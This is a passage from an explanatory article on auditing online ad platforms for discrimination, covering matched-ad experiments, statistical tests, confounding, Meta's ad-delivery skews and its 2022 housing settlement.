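Researchers usually see only one of the two outcomes, since an employer receives a given application under one name. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) explains that researchers therefore estimate the average effect by comparing different cases. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés and randomly gave them names typical of Black or white Americans. Résumés with the white names drew 50% more callbacks, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal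 Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025).

An ad auditor can submit both versions of the same ad, but the second submission may not get a fresh review. If it comes from the same account, that account now has a longer history, and the platform may recognise a near copy from any account. The gap in rejection rates measures the effect of the signal only if:

- chance determines which account submits which version, and in what order
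- both versions comply with the policy
- the decision on one ad does not affect the decision on another
- the platform's system stays the same during the test
- the system can detect the signal

Auditors can easily overlook whether a classifier can detect the racial signal in an ad. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records and then surveyed people about them. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American but which respondents did not recognise as such. An auditor cannot survey a classifier in this way, so if a platform treats ads for Maurice's Bakery and Greg's Bakery alike, its classifier may not respond to race or may have had no way to infer it.

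### An enforcement experiment

An auditor could run the dinner test in six steps.

1. **Write the base ads.** A program can vary the town, date, menu and photograph. The software that Matias and colleagues used in 2018 drew on election records, a retailer's album catalogue and National Park Service data, and election lawyers advised on the designs.
2. **Make two versions of each ad.** Only the venue changes, in the ad and on the page it links to. The auditor uses many church and mosque names, so that a reaction to one name does not decide the result.
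3. **Check that both versions comply.** Reviewers who do not know the purpose of the test judge the ads against the policy, and each reviewer sees only one version of any base ad. Because reviewers may share the platform's bias, others judge copies that say only "at our hall". Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, cite a field trial that masked race in police reports in a similar way before prosecutors read them.
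4. **Assign accounts and order at random.** The accounts have the same age, country, payment method and history. Each submits equal numbers of church and mosque ads, but never both versions of one ad.
5. **Record the first decisions, then appeal.** The auditor notes the reason for each rejection and how long the decision took. Appeals wait until every first decision is in, because winning one could improve an account's standing.
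6. **Compare the pairs under a plan registered in advance.** The plan should cover rejections for unexpected reasons. In 2018 Facebook blocked one album ad because the cover showed too much skin. Matias and colleagues changed the image, resubmitted the ad and did not count the rejection, since they were testing only the election policies.

The page that hosts the ads should also be neutral, such as a local events listing. In the 2018 audit, testers created a separate Facebook page for each type of ad, so the gap between park ads and album ads may be partly due to the pages. The audit's comparison of left-leaning and right-leaning issue ads had a similar flaw, because the ads also differed in topic.

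Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of dinner ads and gets these results:

| Platform's decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approves both versions | 940 |
| Rejects both versions | 20 |
| Rejects only the mosque version | 30 |
| Rejects only the church version | 10 |

The platform rejects 5% of the mosque ads and 3% of the church ads, an average effect of two percentage points. The usual test for paired data, McNemar's test, sets aside the 960 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If the signal had no effect, the other 40 should split about evenly:

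(30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2 standard deviations

This is well above the 1.96 that most federal courts look for. An auditor who treated the ads as two unrelated samples would get only about 2.3, so pairing makes the same data more informative. The impact ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.97, or 0.98, so the platform easily passes the four-fifths rule.

Some of the 40 split decisions may be noise, since a platform can reach different decisions on the same ad on different days. The auditor can measure this noise by resubmitting some ads unchanged.

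If the signal is in the name of the page or account, each account can carry only one signal, so the auditor has to randomise whole accounts and may need hundreds of them. Public disclosure is another practical problem. Matias and colleagues had planned for testers to apply for authorisation as political advertisers, but dropped the idea because the platforms' public reports would have revealed who the testers were.

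### What happens without matched accounts

Suppose a platform ignores religion but distrusts new accounts. It rejects 10% of compliant ads from accounts less than three months old and 2% of those from older accounts. An auditor who collects compliant ads from real churches and mosques might find this:

| | Churches | Mosques |
|---|---|---|
| Ads from new accounts | 200 | 800 |
| Ads from older accounts | 800 | 200 |
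| Share of all ads rejected | 3.6% | 8.4% |

The platform rejected the mosques' ads at 2.3 times the rate of the churches' ads, although it would have made the same decisions if every venue had been a church.

A difference in payment country could also mislead an auditor. Russian advertisers paid in roubles for ads aimed at American voters in 2016, and critics said Facebook should have noticed. A system built after that may well flag foreign payments, so a mosque whose treasurer uses an overseas bank card could have ads rejected because of the card. The landing page matters too, because a donation form might trigger checks that a plain events page would not.

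An account with many past rejections may belong to a careless advertiser or to one that the platform has treated unfairly. Comparing only accounts with equal records removes the effect of carelessness, but it also removes the effect of earlier discrimination. An experiment can start with accounts that have no rejections, but some of them will have rejections by the tenth ad. The auditor should therefore analyse each account's first ad separately.

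### When platform records are enough

In the invented example, anyone with the platform's records could compare ads from accounts of similar age, find that the two groups' rejection rates are equal, and see that account age explains the overall difference. Matching applies this idea by pairing ads with similar recorded features, and regression adjusts for many features at once.

Both methods require what Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. In the dinner example, let *S* be the venue an ad actually names and *X* everything the auditor has recorded about the ad and its account. Then, among submitted ads:

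*R*(church) and *R*(mosque) are independent of *S*, given *X*

This means that the platform would be equally likely to reject two ads with the same recorded features if they named the same venue. The condition fails if the platform uses a feature that the auditor has not recorded and that is more common in one group.

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large US county. They compared cases with similar charges and criminal histories, and found that race and gender had little effect on whether prosecutors brought charges. They also calculated how much an unrecorded factor could have changed the result. This check is essential because a prosecutor may have read a witness statement that the researchers never saw.

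The condition is more plausible for an ad classifier than for a prosecutor, because a classifier uses a fixed list of inputs and the platform can log them all. However, a platform with that much access can more simply copy its real ads, change the signal and run the classifier again, without publishing anything. Regression is more useful for decisions by human reviewers, which the platform cannot rerun.

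The records must also overlap, meaning they include comparable ads from both groups. If every mosque in the data writes its ads partly in Arabic and no church does, the auditor has no comparable church ads to match with the mosques' ads.

The order of events also matters. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying the effect of a decision-maker's perception of a person's race, so the cause begins to operate at the moment of perception. An auditor can then adjust for what happened before that moment without adjusting for what resulted from the perception. Greiner's blog post *Causation and Manipulation, V* notes that entire lawsuits sometimes depend on this distinction. Suppose a classifier rejects ads and human reviewers hear the appeals. The classifier's rejection happens before the reviewer sees the ad, so an auditor can test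 the reviewers for discrimination even if the classifier also discriminates, though the result applies only to ads that reach them.

Outside auditors rarely have suitable records. Matias and colleagues point out that even a complete list of submitted ads could mislead them. If one candidate's staff were better at advertising, fewer of that candidate's ads might be rejected, and the platform could look biased when it was not.

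### Controlling for too much

Leaving out a relevant factor can cause omitted-variable bias. Auditors can also make the opposite mistake by adjusting for a factor that is part of the group difference they want to measure.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses at length a standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio just below 0.80. Within departments the gap vanished, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for each applicant. Comparing applicants within departments makes sense for testing whether admissions staff treated women worse than men, but it can't show whether the university allocated places in a way that disadvantaged women, because it removes the differences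 between departments.

Product categories raise the same problem in advertising. Suppose a platform rejects 20% of health ads and 2% of all others. Women's firms submit 800 health ads and 200 others, and men's firms submit 200 health ads and 800 others. The platform rejects 16.4% of the women's ads and 5.6% of the men's, but within each category it rejects both groups' ads at the same rate. The platform could say that it treats women and men equally. The women could reply that the health policy is the problem, and comparing rejection rates within categories cannot show whether they are right.

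Adjusting for the classifier's own risk score would be even worse. Ads with the same score get the same decision, so the gap would disappear even if the classifier added points for the word "mosque".

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) offer a way to choose what to adjust for. They use the available data to estimate how well each decision would serve the decision-maker's legitimate aim, adjust for that estimate alone, and then test how sensitive the result is to factors missing from the data. They tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that traditional tests could mislead.

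For ads, the estimate would be the probability that an ad breaks the policy, based on independent reviewers' labels. If the platform rejects 4% of men's ads and 12% of women's ads that have the same 5% probability of a violation, differences in product category do not justify the gap. The method works only where the aim is measurable and, like a comparison of error rates, it does not assess the policy itself.

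### Can only the signal change?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no experiment can change race while everything else stays fixed. In this view, race consists of physical appearance, a history of unequal treatment and the meanings people attach to race. If a Black and a white applicant have the same high school diploma, an employer who knows that schools in Black neighbourhoods have been neglected may value the two diplomas differently. A diploma from a mostly white school would lead the employer to make other assumptions about the Black applicant, so the researcher has no neutral way to present the qualification.

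One reply is that auditors do not need to change anyone's race. Weinberger compares an audit to a test of whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Similarly, an auditor changes the name on a résumé to one the applicant could plausibly have had if they were another race. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) also treats race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary.

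Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that perceiving someone's race changes how people interpret everything else about them. If prosecutors read that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, they may find the white suspect's presence there surprising and the Black suspect's unremarkable. Giving both cases the same location therefore makes them differ in what the location suggests about each suspect.

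Mossé and colleagues defend causal tests but accept much of this criticism. They treat race as a summary of many more specific features, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. On this view, changing a name reveals an effect of race only if changing other racial features would have similar effects. Ad auditors can check this by signalling the same group through names, photographs and neighbourhoods. If rejections rise with only one of these signals, the platform may be reacting to something peculiar to that signal.

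The criticism is most serious when a test finds no difference. The dinner ads have identical wording, but a real mosque might advertise an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan, and include an Arabic greeting. If the classifier mistakes Arabic religious phrases for extremism, a test using the matched ads will miss the problem because those ads contain no such phrases. Mossé and colleagues conclude that a null result shows that there is no discrimination only if the test covers every comparison that matters morally. An auditor could also compare iftar ads with Easter supper ads, though these differ in more than one respect.

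When a test finds a difference, both sides can usually accept it as evidence. Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies "important and valuable" and says they persuade people because most already agree that the candidates deserve the same treatment. Ad auditors have an advantage because a published policy sets out which features should matter. If both dinner ads comply, the platform has no stated reason to reject either.

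### Ads about the group itself

That advantage shrinks when the group is the subject of the ad. Kohler-Hausmann imagines sending a man and a woman to job interviews with identical résumés and identical skirts. The skirts match, but an employer will not see them as equivalent. Whether rejecting the man is discrimination depends on what dress rules an employer may fairly impose. An auditor who replaces "menopause" with a male condition has the same difficulty, and several comparisons are possible:

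| Ad to compare with the menopause ad | What changes | What a higher rejection rate for the menopause ad would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The same treatment, described as "for hot flushes" | One word | The system reacts to the word "menopause" |
| An erection treatment in equally explicit language | Sex and condition | The platform applies its adult-content policy more strictly to women's products |
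| A men's hair-loss treatment | Sex, condition and any link to sex or reproduction | Little, because too much has changed |

The comparison with the erection treatment ad is closest to the companies' complaint. The auditor still has to defend it openly, because matching the ads' wording doesn't establish whether they deserve the same decision.

The Supreme Court divided over a similar choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men and found sex discrimination, since the employer would have kept her. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

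An auditor testing an ad that shows two men kissing faces the same choice. Replacing one man with a woman produces a straight couple, while replacing both produces a lesbian couple. If the platform rejects all ads with same-sex couples as "sexual" and approves those with straight couples, only the first change affects the result. An auditor who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that the platform doesn't treat gay people worse.

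### Evidence of treatment or of impact?

A matched test resembles the evidence in a disparate treatment case. In *Bostock*, the Court said the usual causal test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Gaebler and colleagues likewise say the effect they estimate closely matches the legal idea of disparate treatment.

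The match is imperfect. A test can show that the word "mosque" raised the rejection rate, but not that anyone at the company intended this, since a classifier can learn the pattern from past decisions. Title VII also has a broader standard that lets a plaintiff win by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed.

Disparate impact concerns a practice's effect on the real pool of people, including the differences between them that a matched test removes. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) studies how discrimination in one decision can lead to disparities in later ones. For example, if police discriminate, Black applicants are more likely to have criminal records, and an employer who treats all records alike will still reject Black applicants more often. A matched test that compares applicants with equal records would not detect this disparity.

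The same can happen with ads. Suppose a platform rejects half of all ads from new accounts and 2% of those from older ones, and that 60% of mosques' ads come from new accounts, against 20% of churches'. In a matched test, the platform treats the two groups identically. In the real pool, it rejects 31% of mosques' ads and 12% of churches', which gives an impact ratio of 0.78 for approvals. The legality of this would depend on whether a statute applies and whether the platform can justify rejecting so many ads from new accounts. The Office of Legal Counsel, which accepts disparate impact only as a sign of probable intent, would be harder to persuade that it is unlawful.

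Bohren and colleagues propose an "iterated audit" to capture effects that build up over time. In one of their experiments, employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, who then found it harder to get the experience that later employers rewarded. In another, differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women led to unequal hiring in science and technology. An ad auditor could adapt the idea by keeping each account's early rejections on its record in later rounds, or by writing each group's ads in the wording its members typically use.

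The two kinds of evidence can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose a platform wrongly rejects 5% of mosques' compliant ads and 3% of churches', as in the dinner test, and catches every violation. If 1% of mosques' ads and 3% of churches' ads break the policy, the platform rejects about 6% of each group's ads. The impact ratio is 1.00, although the platform is more likely to reject a compliant ad from a mosque than one from a church.

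## What have audits of ad delivery found, and would the rule fail them?

Auditors can also use matched ads to study delivery, by tracking who sees each one. Since 2019 they have repeatedly found that Meta steers ads for jobs, homes and colleges towards different groups, even when the advertiser targets them all at the same audience. Many of the skews look large enough to fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. But an ad's impact ratio depends on who could have seen it, and outsiders can only estimate that.

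### How a paired-ad audit works

The method comes from Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*. To compare delivery by race, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Get the voter file of a state that records race, such as North Carolina, and split the state's media regions into two sets.
2. List Black voters from one set and the same number of white voters from the other, and upload the list to the platform as the audience. The largest list in the 2019 study had about 900,000 voters of each race.
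3. Create two ads with the same budget, goal and audience, and wait until the platform has approved both.
4. Start the ads at the same moment and record how many people each one reaches in each region. The region reveals the viewer's race. Viewers who turn up elsewhere, about 10% in the 2019 study, don't count.
5. Compare the Black share of one ad's viewers with the Black share of the other's.
6. Swap the regions and repeat.

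To compare delivery by sex on Facebook, the auditor can skip the regions, because Facebook reports how many men and women saw an ad.

Step 5 uses the same significance test as the warehouse example. If each ad reaches 1,500 people and Black users make up 52% of one ad's viewers and 44% of the other's, the gap is about 4.4 standard deviations.

Running the ads together rules out several innocent explanations for a difference in their delivery, because these would affect both ads equally. More white users may be online that day, other advertisers may be bidding heavily for women, or Meta may have matched fewer Black voters to accounts.

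Other explanations for the gap remain possible. Users may respond differently to the ads because their content differs, or they may know one advertiser better. The significance test treats the two sets of viewers as separate people, though some users may see both ads. The ads also compete with each other for the same users, which could in theory widen the gap. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran some of their ads separately to check this and found similar skews.

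### How large the skews are

In the first study, Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours. They ran five versions of each ad, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman, or no person. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The researchers compared all 55 pairs of jobs, and most of the differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing.

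They also advertised homes for rent and for sale. Facebook showed these ads to men and women about equally, but the Black share of viewers ranged from 51% for cheap houses for sale to 73% for luxury rentals.

In their study of college ads, Imana and colleagues paired for-profit colleges with public ones that admitted a similar range of students and also offered online degrees. The first ads showed only a campus or a logo. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad had the larger share of Black users in its audience, and the difference was significant in five. When the researchers used ads with students' faces from the colleges' own campaigns, the gap for one pair grew from seven percentage points to 11. They also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment. One was DeVry, whose ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared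 with 44% for Colorado State University's.

Political ads show a similar pattern. Among registered voters in North Carolina, Facebook showed an ad for Bernie Sanders to an audience about 69% Democratic and an ad for Donald Trump to one 39% Democratic. A neutral ad encouraging people to vote reached an audience that was 47% Democratic. When Ali and colleagues targeted campaign donors instead, they found no significant difference. They had expected a stronger effect among people so engaged in politics, and suggest that Facebook may have known too little about them to predict their interest.

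The job and housing results predate Meta's system for correcting the delivery of such ads. In 2025 Imana and colleagues reported that the system reduced racial skew in ads labelled as housing but made little difference to an ad labelled as a job. They also ran six ads with the system off, including ones for a hair product, golf, insurance and two universities, each on several audiences. In all 18 tests of race, the Black share of impressions differed from the estimated Black share of the eligible audience by more than ten percentage points. In 15 of the 18 tests of sex, the corresponding difference was less than five points.

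Google's ad delivery has received less attention. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a US state agency's use of Google search ads in 2024 to promote a website for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. It ran two campaigns with the same settings, except that Google's automated bidding optimized for clicks in the first and for further activity on the website in the second. Among users whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of impressions in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. The study was not a paired-ad audit, and the researchers could not isolate the cause of the difference. Because these were search ads, a 55% male audience could be even-handed if more men than women were searching for business terms.

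### Prices, predictions and qualifications

An early explanation for skewed delivery was price. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad, meant to be gender-neutral, for careers in science and technology. More men than women saw it, although women were more likely to click. They proposed that women are more expensive to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them, so an advertiser on a limited budget wins more of the auctions for men.

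Ali and colleagues tested this by changing only an ad's budget. At $1 a day, the ad could reach an audience more than 55% male, while at $50 a day the male share could fall below 45%. Price therefore affects who sees an ad, and an employer with little money may reach fewer women without intending to. But price cannot explain why two ads with the same budget, competing for the same users at the same time, reach such different people.

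The main cause there seems to be Facebook's prediction of who will respond. The researchers took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture in the file. When the audience was all US users, the ads with "masculine" pictures reached roughly 60% men and those with "feminine" pictures about 45%, whether or not people could see the pictures. Users' reactions to the invisible pictures can't have caused this difference.

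In the political study, the researchers similarly ran identical ads that sent users to a neutral site about registering to vote but sent Facebook's software to a copy of the Sanders or Trump campaign page. Facebook still steered the ads by political leaning. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the hidden Sanders page as with the hidden Trump page.

A platform might reply that its predictions reflect who is qualified for a job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this by pairing employers that wanted similar skills but had different workforces:

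| Job | More male workforce | More female workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, 98% male drivers | Instacart, over 50% female drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, 19% female staff | Netflix, 35% female technical staff |
| Sales associate | A car dealer, in a sector where women are 18% of sales staff | A jeweller, in a sector where they are 62% |

They ran each pair on three audiences. Facebook's delivery differed significantly by sex in all nine comparisons. For instance, it showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, although anyone qualified for one job was about equally qualified for the other. On LinkedIn, only one comparison was significant, and only just. With nine independent tests, a platform with no skew by sex would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time.

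The researchers had told the platforms to show these ads to people likely to apply, so Facebook could say it was only doing what the advertiser wanted. They therefore repeated the Facebook tests with ads set to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine remained significant. The advertiser's choice of goal accounts for some of the skew, and Facebook's own choices account for the rest.

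### From skews to impact ratios

To convert these results, let *s* be a group's share of the people who saw the ad and *e* its share of the people who could have seen it. With two groups, the ratio of the group's selection rate to the other group's is:

( *s* ÷ *e* ) ÷ ( (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *e*) )

For the group with the lower rate, this is the impact ratio. If the eligible audience is evenly split, *e* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). It equals 0.80 when *s* is 44.4%, so an ad fails if either group makes up less than 44.4% of its viewers.

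The next table assumes an even split in every case.

| Ad | Larger group of viewers | Impact ratio of the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber jobs, by sex | 90% men | 0.11 |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women | 0.18 |
| Taxi jobs | 75% Black | 0.33 |
| Luxury rentals | 73% Black | 0.37 |
| Lumber jobs, by race | 72% white | 0.39 |
| Sanders campaign | 69% Democrats | 0.45 |
| Trump campaign | 61% Republicans | 0.64 |
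| Colorado State University | 56% white | 0.79 |
| Small-business website on Google, seeking clicks | 55% men | 0.82 |
| Neutral voting ad | 53% Republicans | 0.89 |
| DeVry University | 52% Black | 0.92 |
| Cheap houses for sale | 51% Black | 0.96 |

Eight of the 12 fall below 0.80, most by a wide margin. The job ads are the extreme cases the researchers highlighted, so the table does not show how often an ordinary ad would fail. The Google campaign passes even though its skew towards men was statistically significant.

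DeVry's college ad passes comfortably, while Colorado State's narrowly fails because it reached too few Black users. This is strange because the researchers were concerned that Meta steered Black users towards DeVry.

### Why one ad is weaker evidence than two

The results for the two colleges assume that the eligible audience was half Black and half white, but Meta may have matched fewer Black voters than white voters to accounts. In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues estimated that a balanced list produced an eligible audience that was only 42% Black. With that figure, Colorado State's ratio rises to 0.92, which passes, and DeVry's falls to 0.67, which fails. An ad that reached equal numbers of Black and white users would also fail, with a ratio of 0.72.

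The same estimate gives clearer results for the newer tests. If the eligible audience is 42% Black, a ten-point skew in either direction gives a ratio below 0.70, so all 18 tests of race fail the four-fifths rule. The 15 tests of sex with gaps under five points all pass.

The housing ads show an even sharper reversal. Ali and colleagues also ran a generic ad that linked to Google's home page, and about 72% of its viewers were Black. If that ad reached a fair cross-section of the people available, the ad for luxury rentals was delivered almost neutrally, with a ratio of about 0.95, while the ad for cheap houses, which had seemed the most balanced in the table, reached far too few Black users, with a ratio of about 0.40. The generic ad is a better baseline than an assumed even split, but it is imperfect because Facebook may have predicted who would click on it too.

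Location can have a similar effect. In one version of the college audit, Imana and colleagues inferred race from whether the ad was shown in Florida or North Carolina, rather than from regions within one state. A for-profit college's ad reached an audience that was about 52% Black when the Black voters came from one state, and 70% when they came from the other. Assuming an even split, the ratios are 0.92 and 0.43.

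A pair of ads avoids the problem because both have the same eligible audience. If the auditor works out the Black-to-white ratio for each ad and divides one result by the other, *e* cancels out:

pair ratio = ( *s₁* ÷ (1 − *s₁*) ) ÷ ( *s₂* ÷ (1 − *s₂*) )

The ratio for the Colorado State and DeVry ads is (0.44 ÷ 0.56) ÷ (0.52 ÷ 0.48), or about 0.73, regardless of the audience's make-up. The ratio comparing Democrats with Republicans for the Trump and Sanders ads is 0.29.

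An auditor could apply a limit of 0.80 to the pair ratio, but that test would no longer be the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates for one opportunity. The test would also need to check for statistical significance. In one of the LinkedIn trials, among viewers whose sex the researchers could infer, women were 160 of the 305 who saw the car dealer's ad and 166 of the 358 who saw the jeweller's. The pair ratio is 0.78, so a fixed cut-off would have failed LinkedIn, but the gap is only about 1.6 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance.

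Comparing a pair of ads also can't show which one has the skewed audience. Meta may have shown DeVry's ad to too many Black users, or Colorado State's to too few, or both. The political audit dealt with this by adding the neutral voting ad, whose audience fell between those of the two campaigns' ads.

A single ad is still useful evidence when its skew is very large. ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* describes an ad for drivers that a company called Dolese placed through a Facebook portal that did not allow targeting by sex. More than 20,000 people saw it, and 87% were men. For the ad to pass the four-fifths rule, women would have to be less than 16% of the eligible audience, which is unlikely unless Dolese's other targeting choices excluded most women. This is good evidence that men were more likely to see the ad, but without a second ad for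 comparison, nobody can tell how much of the skew came from Facebook's predictions and how much from the price of reaching women.

### Is seeing an ad a selection?

Unlike job applicants, Facebook users don't apply for anything, and someone who misses a job ad may find the same job on a careers website. The chance of seeing any particular ad is very small. Suppose an ad with the racial skew of the lumber ads reaches 720 of 100,000 white users and 280 of 100,000 Black users. The impact ratio is 0.39, but the difference in rates is less than half a percentage point, and more than 99% of each group misses the ad.

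Yet people can't apply for a job they never hear about, and small differences add up over thousands of ads. These differences are also hard for users to correct. Ali and colleagues point out that someone curious about ads aimed at another group can read that group's newspaper or watch its television programmes. Facebook users can't find out as easily which ads they are missing, although anyone can search Meta's public Ad Library.

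If seeing an ad does count as a selection, an auditor has to decide whether to judge ads separately or together. Suppose the lumber and cashier ads each reach 1,000 people. Women make up 100 of the lumber ad's viewers and 850 of the cashier ad's, or 47.5% of the combined total. On the even-split assumption, the combined impact ratio is 0.90, so Facebook would pass on job ads as a whole while mostly showing men and women ads for different jobs. Pooling makes sense if the concern is how many job ads women see, but it hides the steering that worried the researchers.

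The ratio can also change with how long an ad runs. In the longest political test, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 people in a conservative audience on the first day, while the Trump ad reached 7,588, a shortfall of 37%. After a week the figures were 17,964 and 21,792, and the shortfall was 18%. By then Facebook was running out of users it could cheaply show the Trump ad to. An advertiser that spends enough to reach everyone will have an impact ratio of 1.00, even if it pays much more to reach one group.

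### Does users' interest justify a skew?

For some ads, few people would object to an uneven audience. Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best country and hip-hop albums on Facebook. The audience was 80% white for the country list and 13% white for the hip-hop list, so both ads fail the four-fifths rule badly. But if musical tastes differ between the groups, Facebook was doing roughly what its users would want, and equal delivery would show many of them a less useful ad.

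Groups can differ in their interest in serious ads too. In the state agency's campaign for clicks, men clicked on the ads at a higher rate than women. Corpus and Koenecke cite Baumann and colleagues, who showed that when groups respond at different rates, equal delivery reduces an ad's performance even if the platform's predictions are perfect. A regulator who requires equal delivery in such cases therefore has to accept less effective ads.

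The audits give three reasons to doubt that users' interests explain all of the skew. Lambrecht and Tucker's ad reached fewer women than men, even though women were more likely to click on it. Facebook skewed the delivery of ads according to pictures that users could not see. And LinkedIn delivered ads for similar jobs to men and women in similar proportions, which shows that job ads can run online without strong skew. DW quotes Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on several of these audits: "Facebook has decided on behalf of the user whether they are likely to engage".

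A platform that relies on interest as a defence should therefore have to show that its predictions are right. As one remedy, Ali and colleagues suggest that Facebook could switch off its predictions for some ads and show them to a random sample of the eligible audience, which would also produce this evidence. If women in the sample responded to a driving job as often as men, differences in interest would not explain the usual skew. Imana and colleagues describe a related standard, under which qualified men and qualified women should be equally likely to see a job ad. They could not test it because outside auditors have no access to users' profiles.

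Even an accurate prediction of who will click might not be a good reason to withhold a job ad. If 98% of a company's drivers are men, women may ignore its ads because they doubt it would hire them. Facebook would then correctly predict that women are less likely to click, but showing them fewer of the ads would help keep the workforce male. A low probability of clicking also isn't evidence that someone would be a bad driver.

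## What happened when ad delivery was given a numerical pass mark?

In 2022, Meta agreed to keep uneven delivery of US housing ads within set limits, whatever the cause. It built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this, and an outside reviewer compared the results with agreed targets. Meta met the targets in the first and latest published reviews. An independent evaluation then found that the system reduced racial skew, but that ads reached fewer people for the same money.

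### The 2022 settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Facebook and charged it with discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case passed to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022. It objected to three parts of the advertising system:

- targeting options that let landlords and other advertisers choose an audience by race, sex and other protected characteristics
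- Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled a list of people the advertiser supplied, and that could take race, religion and sex into account
- the delivery algorithms, which relied partly on such characteristics to decide who in the audience saw an ad

The department alleged disparate treatment on the grounds that Meta had deliberately classified users and designed algorithms that used the classifications. It also alleged disparate impact, because the algorithms affected groups differently. The department announced a settlement on the day it sued, and the court approved it six days later, so no judge ruled on either theory.

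Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. It also had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads, stop offering housing advertisers any targeting option related to a protected characteristic, and build a system to reduce sex and race disparities in ad delivery. If the department found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would resume. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility".

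In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and the agreement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department said the VRS would "substantially reduce" the disparities. When it launched the system, Meta (2023) said that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when the advertiser cannot target by sex or age. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the company started with housing ads and, by October 2023, had extended the VRS to job and credit ads in the US, an extension the settlement did not require.

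### How the settlement measures skew

The measure compares who saw an ad with who could have seen it. It counts impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. For each group *g*:

eligible ratio of *g* = impressions of all ads shown to eligible users in *g* over the past 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users over the past 30 days

delivery ratio of *g* = this ad's impressions shown to *g* ÷ all of this ad's impressions

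variance = ½ × sum over all groups of | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

Variance here means the smallest share of an ad's impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience, which is different from variance in statistics. Meta calculates it separately for sex, with two groups, and for race, with four. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surname and place.

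In this invented example, an ad narrowly misses a 10% limit for race:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| White | 55% | 66% | 11 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half of that, or 11%. Without halving, each misplaced impression would be counted twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it.

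Because the eligible ratio counts impressions, people who use Facebook a lot count for more. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in the past month each man saw 200 ads and each woman saw 300. The eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women. If the new ad then reaches 400 men and 600 women once each, its variance is zero. But 40% of the men and 60% of the women have seen it, so its impact ratio is 0.67. Meta could reasonably reply that the women were online more and so had more chances to see the ad, but an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to people would still fail it.

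### The targets and the results

The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads with a variance no higher than 5% or 10% over a four-month period, rather than requiring every ad to stay within a limit. The targets rose in stages, with the final ones due by the end of 2023. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results from the reviewer's first and fifth reports, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

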